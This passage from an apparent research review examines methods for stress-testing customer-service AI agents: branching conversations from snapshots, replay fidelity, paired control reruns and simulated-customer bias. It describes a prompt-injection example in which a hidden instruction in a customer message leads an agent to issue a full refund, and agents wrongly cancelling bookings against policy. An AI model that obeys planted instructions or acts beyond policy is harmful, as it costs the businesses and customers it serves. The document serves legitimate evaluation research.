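On the airline tasks, the agent failed almost equally often with and without branches, yet the failures per 100,000 tokens rose from 15.5 to 19.0. Shorter runs account for about 90% of that gain, and for a similar share on the shop tasks. On the telecom tasks the agent did fail more often, in 52% of runs instead of 43%, but shorter runs still account for nearly four-fifths of the gain. (The two effects multiply, so these shares are taken on a logarithmic scale.)

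The agent failed in about 55% of the airline runs, whether the test used eight full runs or two full runs and eight branches.

In the experiment that added the parts one at a time, roughly 70% of the gain in failures per token came from shorter runs and 30% from more failures per run. A mixture of eight full runs and four branches uses about 12% fewer agent tokens per conversation than full runs alone. That reduction alone would raise the rate from 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens to about 15.4, close to the 15.1 that the plain branches achieved. Only the further rise to 16.2 can be attributed to the changed messages.

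Cheaper failures are still useful to a company that wants many examples to study, but they do not show that the agent is more likely to fail when customers behave unusually. On the airline tasks, the agent did not fail noticeably more often with challenging messages than in ordinary conversations.

### The cost of a branch

Nakash and colleagues break down the average number of tokens generated for one airline conversation as follows:

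| Tokens generated | Full run | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4,069 | 3,273 |
| Simulated customer | 1,695 | 1,131 |
| Choosing the branch point and writing three messages | 0 | 430 |
| Total | 5,764 | 4,834 |

The overhead of 430 tokens consists of 103 for choosing the branch point and 109 for each of the three candidate messages. After this overhead, a branch saves 930 tokens, or 16%.

The true reduction in tokens may be larger, because Nakash and colleagues describe the 3,273 agent tokens once as the average for a trajectory under their method, which could include full runs, and once as the average for a branch. In their main results, adding four branches to one full run of each airline task used 549,000 more agent tokens, or about 2,750 per branch, a third less than a full run. The same calculation for the telecom tasks gives about 1,300 per branch, 61% less than a full run.

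Those savings agree well with how much of each conversation the branches reused. The share of tokens in exactly matching prefixes ranged from 34.8% for airline tasks to 58.4% for telecom tasks, where the typical branch started more than halfway through the conversation.

All these figures leave out the text that the models read. Before each reply, the agent reads the policy, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and providers charge for that too. A branch skips the early replies, which require the least reading. Suppose an agent gives ten replies of equal length and a branch starts after the fourth. The branch saves 40% of the generated text. But reply number i requires reading i − 1 earlier exchanges, which adds up to 45 for all ten replies and 6 for the first four, so the branch saves only 13% of that reading. Including the policy and tool descriptions, which are the same length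 each time, brings the reading saved closer to 40%.

A server that keeps the prefix in its KV cache could avoid much of the prompt processing at the start of a branch, but Nakash and colleagues did not measure any speed-up.

Reading also adds to the overhead. The program sends the conversation to a model four times for each branch, once to choose the branch point and three times to write candidates. Nakash and colleagues write that they count prompt tokens, but a prompt containing a whole conversation cannot fit into 103 or 109 tokens, so their figures must cover only the output. If the transcript is about 5,800 tokens long, the model reads about 23,000 tokens across the four requests. At the prices they list for GPT-OSS-120B, that costs about a tenth of a cent. The text an expensive agent generates in a full run costs about four cents, so the overhead is nearer 2% than the 0.2% they calculate.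 It is still small compared with what a branch saves.

### Mistakes made before the branch point

Both measures depend on the final-state check, which causes a problem when the agent makes its mistake before the branch begins.

Suppose the agent wrongly cancels booking EHGLP3 after the customer's third message, and the customer then asks when the refund will arrive. If the evaluator replaces that question, the new run will fail whatever the customer asks, because the booking is already cancelled in the snapshot. Four branches from that point would turn one mistake into five failed trajectories, and the four extra ones would use few tokens because the branches are short. The number of failures per 100,000 tokens would rise, although the evaluator had learned nothing new. The number of failing tasks would not change, so it is the safer of the two measures here.

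DIVERT alternates between branching from failed and successful conversations, and over half of GPT-OSS-120B's airline runs failed, so many branches must have started in conversations that had gone wrong or were about to. Because Nakash and colleagues do not separate failures inherited from the original conversation from new ones, it is unknown how many branches started after the mistake. Branches failed no more often than full runs on the airline tasks, so if some inherited their failures, the rest failed less often than full runs.

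This would be fairly easy to check for because the snapshot contains the database. A program could look for any change that the answer key doesn't allow and count the affected branches separately. Someone would have to read the prefix to find mistakes that leave no trace in the database, such as quoting the customer a wrong price. The problem is probably smaller in the telecom tasks, because the check is whether the phone works at the end and the agent can often undo a wrong setting.

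### An answer key written for another message

The program scores every branch against the original answer key, but a new message can make that key wrong by adding a request as well as by changing the customer's reason. For example, a customer told to move a flight to Saturday might also ask for a second suitcase. If the agent adds the suitcase, as the policy permits, the database no longer matches the key and the agent is marked as failing.

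This kind of error can inflate both measures. It can add a task to the coverage count even if the agent made no mistakes on it. Coverage may be especially prone to this error because the instruction to challenge the agent in a new way makes the model that writes the messages more likely to vary the request.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, requires a separate check of the simulated customer's behavior before scoring a conversation. The expected final database is correct only if the customer follows its goal. If the customer does not, an agent may miss that state "through no fault of its own". The check looks for five kinds of customer error that can spoil a result, including requests for changes beyond the stated goal and failure to supply information that the agent needs. DIVERT has no comparable check before it counts a failure.

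Another solution is to control what the customer wants by the end. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) represents a request as a set of goals and changes it by adding, deleting or replacing a goal. In an airline version, a customer might start with {move the flight to Friday, add a suitcase} and later replace Friday with Saturday. The final set determines the correct result. The researchers choose changes that always leave the customer with the original task's request, so they can keep the original scoring. An evaluator could restrict DIVERT's new messages in the same way, but that would exclude every message that calls for a different decision.

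Without such safeguards, someone has to read the failures. Reading the most important ones would not take long, because on the airline tasks the eight branches exposed failures in only seven tasks that the first two full runs had missed.

### Faults in the original tasks

Some of the original airline tasks had wrong answer keys even before any messages were changed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had keys that were inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving those tasks out raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50.

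The shop tasks seem to be in better condition. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review one run of each of 112 tasks in the revised version. The experts disagreed with the official result on 11. In eight of these, the agent had succeeded but the program recorded a failure. The other three were failures recorded as successes. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed because it transferred the customer without changing the database. Barres and colleagues have since corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in all three domains.

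Nakash and colleagues do not state which version of the tasks they used. If they used the original airline tasks, at most 25 of the 44 failing tasks were faulty, so at least 19 of the 25 sound tasks also had a failure. Those failures would remain after the faulty tasks were corrected. Branching's advantage over eight full runs might disappear, because it is only three tasks and all three could be faulty.

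The effect on that comparison depends on the type of fault. A task whose answer key is always wrong will fail under either method, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. A task with an ambiguous brief fails only when the conversation takes a certain turn, and branching will find more of these failures because it looks for unusual turns. Branching is therefore likely to uncover badly written tasks as well as agent errors. This helps the people who maintain the tests, but the coverage count includes both as agent failures.

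### The check on intent

In Nakash and colleagues' intent check, 186 of the changed messages (25.27%) and 207 of the originals (28.12%) missed the purpose of the task. They conclude that their method slightly improves how well messages keep to that purpose, but the data are also compatible with no improvement. They report 700 cases, although the percentages imply about 736. With that many, and treating the messages as independent, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favor of the originals to 7 points in favor of the changed messages.

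The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model that played the customer. It saw only single messages, so a reply such as "Yes, the second one" would have been hard to connect with any purpose. This may be one reason the originals did so badly.

Even if the two rates are equal, a quarter of the changed messages is a lot to leave in the results. Nakash and colleagues do not report how many of the 186 messages led to a recorded failure, or how many failing tasks would remain without them, though they have the labels to work this out. If the airline advantage of three tasks persisted without those branches, it would be much harder to attribute to customers who had strayed from the task.

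## Checking that the changed message caused the different outcome

The agent cancelled Anya Garcia's booking after she quoted an insurance number, but with only one run of each message, chance or a faulty restoration could also have caused the cancellation. An evaluator can check the restoration by comparing restored copies with a separate run, and can measure the effect of chance by resending the original message many times.

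### Snapshots that agree with one another and are still wrong

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (Salesforce, 2026) measured how faithfully snapshots restore a test. They used a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to fill in the hidden cells of a grid, and they made the calls fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. They replaced the language model with a fixed program that repeated any failed call, so only the tool failures could vary. They then saved 24 different states partway through, restored them and compared each continuation with the live run.

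| Compared with the live run | States that differed, 5% tool failures | States that differed, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by replaying the recorded calls | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot, same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot, with the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored snapshots had the same hashes as the saved ones, and five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 states. An evaluator who relied on either check alone would have concluded that the snapshots worked.

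The snapshot didn't save the program's position in its seed's sequence of random numbers, so the copies drew different numbers from the live run. Suppose the live run has used 30 numbers when the program saves the snapshot. Its next tool call takes the 31st number, but a copy restored into a new process with the same seed takes the first. All five copies take the first, so they match one another but not the live run. They differed from it about as often as if they had used an unrelated sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, the differences disappeared.

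It is unclear how much this would matter in a customer-service test. The program that stood in for the model retried each call until it succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every state and condition. A language model might also retry, or it might apologize and transfer the customer, and the experiment does not show which. The tools in τ-bench do not fail at random, so they cannot cause this fault. A company that simulates timeouts in its booking system could encounter it, and a final-state check might not detect it.

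### What a database copy leaves out

Random numbers also affected replays in a second experiment. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as phone, email and music. They ran the recorded code again in a fresh copy of the apps. With the original settings reconstructed as well as they could, 42 runs matched the originals in all printed output, database changes and the final verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

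Most of the mismatches under the original settings were superficial. In 25 of the 29 runs, the code printed slightly different text about the expiry of a login token, the string of characters that proves a user has logged in. When the researchers let those runs continue, 24 reached the same database changes and verdict as before, and one ran out of resources. In the other four runs, the printed text and the verdict matched, but the databases differed in details that included stored text messages and password-reset codes.

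Comparing only the verdicts would therefore have passed 70 of the 71 runs, while comparing every printed character would have rejected many that ended correctly. Neither standard suits every test, because a live agent reads the printed text and might act on a difference that recorded code ignores.

Two copies with matching databases can still behave differently later. One of the AppWorld runs had logged in 20 times. In one reconstruction each login produced a new token, and in the other every login produced the same one, yet both reconstructions passed all the checks. Liu and Lu then added a few lines of code that logged out and tried to add a playlist using the token from the first login. This worked in the reconstruction with 20 tokens. In the other, logging out had revoked the only token, so the app rejected the request. The app keeps its list of revoked tokens outside the database, so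 nobody could have predicted this by comparing databases.

An airline might record which customers have passed the identity check in a separate login service, which a snapshot of the bookings would not include. After a restore, the agent might find that a customer it had already verified was no longer logged in, and the evaluator might blame the changed message for what followed.

Restoring a file can also fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved AppWorld databases back into place, the program kept using the versions it already had in memory. They noticed only because they compared fingerprints of the data after the restore.

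### Exact replay and equal failure rates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who explain an agent's behavior by replaying it to publish a "replay certificate". The certificate gives the measured rate at which restored states agree with a reference run under fixed conditions, and the required rate the researchers chose beforehand. The reference must be the live run or a state rebuilt from the recorded actions, because a second copy of the snapshot would have the same faults. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed included this measurement.

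How closely restored conversations must match uninterrupted ones depends on the claim. To show what would have happened in Garcia's own conversation had one message been different, a tester needs exact replay, in which the restored conversation continues word for word like the original if nothing is changed. To show that quoting a number makes a wrongful cancellation more likely, the tester only needs restored conversations to end in wrongful cancellations as often as uninterrupted ones do, even if individual runs differ.

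Equal rates are easier to achieve but take many runs to demonstrate. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 continuations from the snapshot and 100 from a state rebuilt by replaying the recorded actions, and the agent fails in 5% of each set. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates still runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points.

Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical τ²-bench requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four repeated calls they could compare returned the same reply. All 34 calls returned the same reply on a server they controlled. Four calls is a very small sample, and the researchers could not rule out that the service had ignored the seed.

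*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee the same reply each time. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that word. Some recent models also do not accept a temperature setting. Running a model on the evaluator's own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, avoids these problems, and Shah found that runs replayed exactly under these conditions.

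DIVERT's snapshots include the random seed, but Nakash and colleagues do not list a position in the random sequence among the contents. Whether that matters depends on how the program uses the seed. If it seeds a generator inside the test program, a restored conversation could restart the sequence, as in the grid experiment. If it sends the seed to the model's server with each request, the server starts a new sequence for every reply, so no position needs to be saved. Exact replay then depends on the server. One of the two main agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs on Google's servers.

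Nakash and colleagues do not report how often the agent repeated its original reply in a restored conversation with the original message. For DIVERT's purpose, equal failure rates would be enough. A company that wants to know whether its agent gives in to customers who quote invented numbers does not need to reproduce Garcia's conversation word for word.

### Sending the original message again

Outcomes can vary by chance even when the earlier steps are restored exactly. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that carry out tasks on websites. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each from the start, with the same settings and a temperature of 0, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. They also replayed 536 failed runs. When they restored the steps before the mistake exactly and let the agents continue, the same failure recurred in 81%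 of attempts, compared with 68% when the agents started over.

In about a fifth of the replays, the original failure did not come back even though the steps leading up to it were unchanged. The instability of a customer-service agent may well be smaller, because websites change more than a test database does and a language model decided whether two failures were the same. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time. Even so, a single original run is a poor standard of comparison for a branch.

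The remedy is to rerun the conversation from the same point with the original message. After enough reruns, the evaluator knows how often the agent fails from that point without the change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, where they replaced single assistant messages.

DIVERT has no such control for individual branches. The plain branches in its ablation are the closest to one, but their wording can differ from the original. Nakash and colleagues also report only averages over tasks, so readers can't tell whether the insurance number affected Garcia's agent.

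### ReplayRCA and its paired control

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) is a benchmark that includes the unchanged rerun in its score. It simulates an online retailer's back office, where an agent handles jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries but has no customer to talk to. When the agent fails a job, another model reads the whole record, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent finish the job.

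It does this five times. It also runs five continuations from the same step with the agent's original action, which the researchers call a "paired placebo". The score of a correction is

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where t is the chosen step, aₜ is the original action, a′ is its replacement, k is the number of continuations (here 5) and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the new action and in one of five after the old one, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 points.

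Before each test, the program reruns all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the record byte for byte. This works because the simulated back office contains no randomness. It deals with most of the restoration problems described above, but the agent's own replies still vary.

Subtracting the control can change which model's corrections look better. Claude Fable 5.1's corrections led to success in 47.7% of continuations and Claude Opus 5.5's in 45.5%. After subtracting the control, Opus scored 42.9 points and Fable 36.1, because Fable had more often chosen to correct steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway. This is only an illustration, since none of the differences between the 13 models remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

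The starting point also matters. In one job the agent paid several refunds and then sent the customer an incomplete email. In control runs that repeated its original action, it completed the job correctly in one of five continuations from the email, three of five from the last refund before it and none of five from an earlier point. One model chose to change the amount of that last refund, and all five continuations failed. The change appears useless compared with the single original run, which also failed, but harmful compared with the control from the same refund, although five runs of each are too few to be sure. A control is valid only for the step it starts from, so an evaluator cannot use the failure rate of full runs for every branch.

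### Dropping unstable conversations

Canale and Soulis started with 143 candidate runs, 78 failures and 65 successes. They continued each run five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, with that action unchanged. They kept a failed run if at most one of its five continuations succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. This left 103 runs, 62 failures and 41 successes.

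Of the 65 successful runs, 24 failed at least twice in five attempts even though the program had changed nothing. In a test like DIVERT, an evaluator could have branched from any of those 24 and blamed the new message for the failure.

Removing unstable runs makes sense for a benchmark that compares how well models repair failures, because a run that often succeeds without a repair provides little evidence that a repair worked. A company testing its own agent should keep them, because unchanged reruns can reveal failures as well as serve as a control. If the agent cancels an uninsured booking in two of five unchanged reruns, it is unreliable with an ordinary customer, and the company has learned this without having to write a difficult message.

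### Finding the step where chance enters

Shah applies the same idea to each of the agent's steps in turn. The tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, can force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. It can also "resample" a step by asking the same model to decide again from exactly the same input, then continuing from the new decision. For the agent's first reply after the branch point, resampling is the same as an unchanged rerun.

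In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call is the harmful action, but it only carries out a decision the agent already made. Resampling can locate that decision. If the agent often refuses when it starts again from the decision, but almost never does when it starts again from the refund call, it committed to the refund between those two points.

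Resampling an early step can be misleading because it also redraws all the later steps. Looking up the order may have nothing to do with the refund, but a rerun from the lookup will sometimes end differently because the agent makes different decisions afterwards. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step at which resampling still changes it by more than chance would explain.

The evidence for this rule comes from small artificial models in which Shah had planted the cause. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the rule picked that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and the effects of single steps added up to more than the true total. A different calculation, which divides the total effect among the steps, gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the remaining step almost nothing, so the sum was close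 to the true total of 0.91. These checks show that the arithmetic works when the cause is known, but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's conversation, where the cause isn't known beforehand.

### Twenty runs of each message

For a customer's message, the calculation in ReplayRCA becomes the failure rate after the changed message minus the failure rate after the original. Suppose an evaluator restores Garcia's conversation 40 times from the same snapshot, sends each message 20 times and gets these results:

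| Message | Wrongly cancelled | Did not cancel | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed, with an insurance number | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| Original, with a receipt | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The difference is 40 percentage points. Its standard error, with p₁ and p₂ as the two failure rates and n as the number of runs of each message, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.2475/20 + 0.0475/20) ≈ 0.12.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 40 ± 24, or 16 to 64 points. This formula is unreliable when one group contains only a single failure. Newcombe's method, which combines separate intervals for the two rates, handles such cases better and gives about 13 to 61 points. If the message made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100 times. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the new message makes a wrongful cancellation more likely, but can't tell whether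 it adds 15 points or 60.

One run of each message would have been weak evidence. If the true cancellation rates are 5% after the original message and 45% after the changed one, the agent refuses after the original and cancels after the changed message in 0.95 × 0.45, or 43%, of such pairs. In 52% of pairs it cancels in neither run, and the evaluator misses a serious weakness. If the change has no effect and the agent cancels a quarter of the time after either message, it would still refuse after the original and cancel after the changed message, as Nakash and colleagues report for Garcia, in 0.75 × 0.25, or 19%, of pairs. An evaluator who tried ten ineffective messages, with one fresh pair of runs for each, would have an 87% chance of seeing this pattern at least once.

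Five runs of each are often not enough for a single branch either. Five failures against one only just reaches the usual 5% significance level, and four against one does not. Canale and Soulis can work with five because they average over 62 failed runs, but an evaluator testing one message has no such average.

The way the evaluator chooses branches can also distort the comparison. DIVERT produces many branches, and people will look more closely at those that failed. If the failure that drew their attention counts as one of the 20 runs, the failure rate will be too high, so all 20 should be new. Testing many branches can also produce false positives. With four branches for each of the 50 airline tasks, up to ten of the 200 would pass a 5% test by luck even if no message had any effect. The evaluator should use a stricter threshold or repeat the tests that passed.

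At about 2,750 agent tokens per airline branch, forty continuations use as many tokens as 27 full runs of the task. But only the failures that matter need this check. Checking one branch for each of the seven airline tasks in which only DIVERT's branches exposed failures would take about 770,000 agent tokens, a little over half of what the test itself used. Changed messages that start from the same snapshot can share one set of unchanged reruns.

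The comparison also protects against some faults in the snapshot. If the restored database lacks a booking, the agent will run into the same problem with both messages, and the unchanged reruns will fail more often than the original run would suggest. That is a reason to inspect the snapshot, but it doesn't replace comparing the snapshot with a separate run, because a fault could make the agent more likely to fail on one message than on the other. The difference between the two sets of reruns would then be measured from a state that never occurred in the original conversation.

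Even a clear difference in outcomes does not show which part of the message caused it. To separate the effect of the insurance number from that of Garcia's statement about the receipt, the evaluator could run another 20 continuations with the statement but without the number.

### Using the same random draws for both messages

An evaluator who controls the server may need fewer runs if they use the same random draws for both messages. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to comparisons between language models.

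The usual way of picking a word at random can be described as giving each possible word a score based on its probability, adding a random number to each score, and picking the word with the highest total. If two models receive the same random numbers and give the words similar probabilities, they will mostly pick the same words. Any remaining differences come mainly from the models themselves rather than from chance.

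If R and R′ are the two outcomes, the variances are related by

Var(difference, separate draws) = Var(difference, shared draws) + 2 Cov(R, R′),

where the covariance on the right is the one under shared draws. It is positive if the two outcomes tend to be good or bad together. In that case, sharing the draws reduces the variance, and the evaluator needs fewer runs for the same precision. The expected difference stays the same. Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

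The method would help much less in Garcia's case. With separate draws and true rates of 45% and 5%, the variance of the difference for one pair of runs is 0.2475 + 0.0475 = 0.295. Shared draws reduce this most if the changed message fails on every draw on which the original fails, which brings the variance down to 0.24, a reduction of about 19%. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the variance would fall from 0.49 to 0.09, or 82%. Sharing draws therefore helps most when both messages often lead to failure and the evaluator is trying to detect a small difference.

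Those are upper limits, and a conversation is unlikely to reach them. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models' answers to the same prompt, whereas here the same agent answers different messages. The shared draws soon apply to different words, and after several turns the two conversations may have little in common. Shah considered shared draws for Causal Agent Replay and left them for later work because of this difficulty. If the outcomes move in opposite directions, the covariance is negative and the evaluator will need more runs than with separate draws.

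## What the customer says after the changed message

The agent usually replies differently to a changed message, and the evaluator then has to supply the customer's next message. The evaluator can resend the customer's messages from the original run or, as DIVERT does, let the simulated customer write new ones.

In the branch of Anya Garcia's conversation, the agent cancelled only after she confirmed. If the evaluator had instead resent her next message from the original run, she would have insisted that she was insured, which nobody had denied, and would not have given the confirmation that the policy requires. An agent that follows the confirmation rule would then have asked again, and the test might have missed the failure.

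A recorded reply can also create a failure. Suppose the agent originally offered two flights and the customer answered "the second one". After a changed message, the agent instead asks which of two credit cards to charge, and the recorded answer selects the second card. If that is the wrong card, the final-state check fails the agent even though it followed the customer's answer. A script can also have the wrong number of replies. The *User simulation* page for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) gives the example of an agent that needs two values from the user. The agent may ask for them together or one at a time, and a fixed script fits only one of these.

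### Different replies, different questions

Recorded and fresh replies measure different effects of the same change. Let Y(u, m) be 1 if the agent fails when the customer sends message u at the branch point and the messages m afterwards. With recorded replies m*, the effect of replacing u with u′ is

E[Y(u′, m*)] − E[Y(u, m*)],

where E is the average over many runs. With fresh replies it is

E[Y(u′, M′)] − E[Y(u, M)],

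where M′ and M are whatever the simulated customer writes after each message.

The recorded version measures how the changed message affects the agent when the customer's later messages stay the same. The fresh version also includes the effect of how the customer responds, such as by confirming, arguing or giving up. Suppose the insurance number raises wrongful cancellations from 5% to 45% with fresh replies but only from 5% to 10% with recorded ones. Most of the effect would then depend on the customer's later messages, and the confirmation would be the obvious one to examine.

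A company that wants to know how conversations end after a changed message needs new customer replies. The recorded replies are better for tracing an effect to that one message, as long as they still make sense. Reruns with the original message have to get their customer replies the same way as the changed versions, or the comparison will mix the effect of the message with the effect of the replies.

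### Turn Surgery

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues used recorded replies with a method they call Turn Surgery, which changes the assistant's messages rather than the user's. The tasks are general ones, such as writing code, solving math problems and summarizing documents, with no company policy to follow. In one form of each task, the user gives all the information in a single message. In the other, a simulated user reveals it piece by piece. All five models tested did worse when the information came piece by piece.

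The researchers looked for conversations where this loss was clear, for example where a model solved a problem given all at once but failed when it came in pieces. They found 977 and selected 237, up to eight per combination of model and task type. In each conversation, they replaced one assistant message with "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages again, had the model write new replies from that point, and scored the final answer. Doing this separately for every assistant message except the last gave 1,440 usable branches, about six per conversation.

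In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, 48.4% of the conversations had a replacement that turned failure into success. On average, replacing the message improved the result at 31.5% of the positions in a conversation, didn't change it at 57.6% and worsened it at 10.8%. The replaced message's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

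The 63.7% figure overstates the effect of the replacements. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so some would have improved on a second attempt even without a replacement, and each had about six attempts. If a failed conversation has a 10% chance of succeeding each time the model regenerates its replies, it has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁶).

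To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran an unedited replay on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They kept the original assistant message, resent the same user messages and had the model regenerate the rest of its output. Compared with these replays, the replacement gave a better result in 57 of 219 branches, a worse one in 35 and the same in 127. The replacements helped on average, with a mean gain of 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). But the control covers only one model, and there is no controlled version of the 63.7% figure.

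The effects of single replacements were not very stable either. The researchers took 60 conversations, picked the replacement with the largest effect in each and ran it twice more. All three runs agreed on whether the result was better, worse or unchanged in only 43 of the 60 conversations, even though the temperature was 0.

Another of their experiments shows that an evaluator who looks only at failures can miss the harm a change does. They replaced all the earlier assistant messages at once and included conversations that had gone well. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

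Recorded replies suit these tasks better than they suit a booking conversation, because most of the user's messages in these tasks add a fact or requirement that holds whatever the assistant said before. A customer's messages more often answer the agent's last question. Li and colleagues state that the effects they report exclude any later adaptation by the user, and warn against treating those effects as evidence of failure rates in deployed systems.

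The method could still help to explain a failure in an airline test. Suppose an agent writes "I'd be happy to cancel that for you" before looking up booking EHGLP3, and later cancels it against the policy. An evaluator could replace the early promise with a neutral request for the same details, resend the customer's messages and see whether the agent still cancels. The customer's next message gives those details, so it would fit either version. If the agent refuses, the recorded messages after that point would probably no longer fit, but the evaluator would already know that the agent refused without the early promise.

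### Turning a recording into conditions

Basing a simulated customer on recorded conversations is a middle option between replaying a fixed recording and simulating the customer freely. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. In its example, a user scolds an agent for committing a code change (saving it to the project's history) too early. If a new agent waits, the complaint no longer applies.

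An earlier system, SWE-Together, handles this by choosing when to send the recorded messages, but it keeps their content and order. SWE-WhatIf instead extracts what the user wanted, what they would accept and the conditions that led them to raise or drop each request. After every agent turn, a language model checks which conditions now hold and writes the next reply based on them. In Garcia's case, the model might have her insist if the agent denies she is insured and confirm if it offers to cancel.

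To test whether the simulated users reacted to the agent, Kim and colleagues ran two versions of it, telling one to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to repeat them. They scored each version by the share of the user's goals it met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf, the version told to avoid those actions won 66.3% of the comparisons. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which is not clearly better than chance.

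SWE-Together's script often had nothing suitable to send when the agent took a new path. In 96.1% of its replays, the simulated user at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf. However, in 52.2% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. In an airline test, such a request could make the answer key wrong.

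### A simulated customer that knows the ending

Fresh replies raise a different problem, which depends on how the evaluator made the simulated customer. A company with many chat logs can train a model to write as its customers do. It may also want to choose the kind of customer, such as an angry one, to see how the agent responds. A common method is to have a language model label each finished conversation, for example as "ends up frustrated", and then train the simulator to predict the customer's messages from the label and the conversation so far. At test time, the evaluator supplies the label and the simulator plays that customer.

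*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method carries the old agent's behavior into the test. If customers in the logs became frustrated because the old agent kept refusing valid claims, the simulator learns to write angry messages whenever it gets the label. It will then write them even to a new agent that approves every valid claim at once. The researchers call this look-ahead bias, because the label contains information about later events that the customer could not have known.

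They illustrate it with a shopping agent that can recommend one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of cases and item 0 in 20%. The old agent recommended each half the time, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A new agent that always recommends item 1 is the best possible agent, with a true success rate of 0.8, but it scores only 0.5 with the simulator. The simulator starts each conversation by drawing a label, "buys" or "leaves", in the same proportions as in the logs, and then simulates a customer with that outcome. In the logs, every customer labelled "buys" bought what the agent recommended, so a simulated customer with that label buys whichever item is offered. The worst possible agent, which always recommends item 0, would also score 0.5, although its true success rate is 0.2.

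The size of the error follows from how much the agent's action reveals about the label. At each turn, the simulated probability of the conversation is off by the factor

P_old(label | conversation before the agent's reply) / P_old(label | conversation after it),

where P_old is the probability in the old agent's logs. For a purchase of item 1, this is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 0.8 × 0.625 gives the false rate of 0.5. The factors multiply over the conversation, and the result is averaged over the labels the conversation could have received. If the agent's replies have no bearing on the label, every factor is 1 and the bias disappears.

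### Correction weights and the length of a conversation

In principle, an evaluator could correct for a simulator like this by weighting each simulated conversation depending on how likely a real customer with that label would have been to write those messages to the new agent. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such weights become very uneven in long conversations.

They work through a case in which customers make request A or request B equally often. With the old agent, all A conversations and half the B conversations succeed. With a stricter new agent, 50% of the A conversations and 10% of the B conversations do. An evaluator asks the simulator for successful conversations only. Among the old agent's successes, two-thirds began with A, so the simulator opens with A two-thirds of the time. Among the new agent's successes, five-sixths would begin with A. To correct the mix, an A conversation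 needs a weight of (5/6)/(2/3) = 1.25 and a B conversation a weight of (1/6)/(1/3) = 0.5. The average weight is 1, and the variance is

(2/3)(1.25 − 1)² + (1/3)(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

That is the variance from one customer message. The weight of a whole conversation is the product of such factors. If each of T messages contributes a variance of at least η (the Greek letter eta), the variance of the product is at least

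(1 + η)^T − 1.

The next table uses η = 0.125. Its last column estimates how many equally weighted conversations would be as informative, using a standard rule of thumb that divides the number of conversations by one plus the variance.

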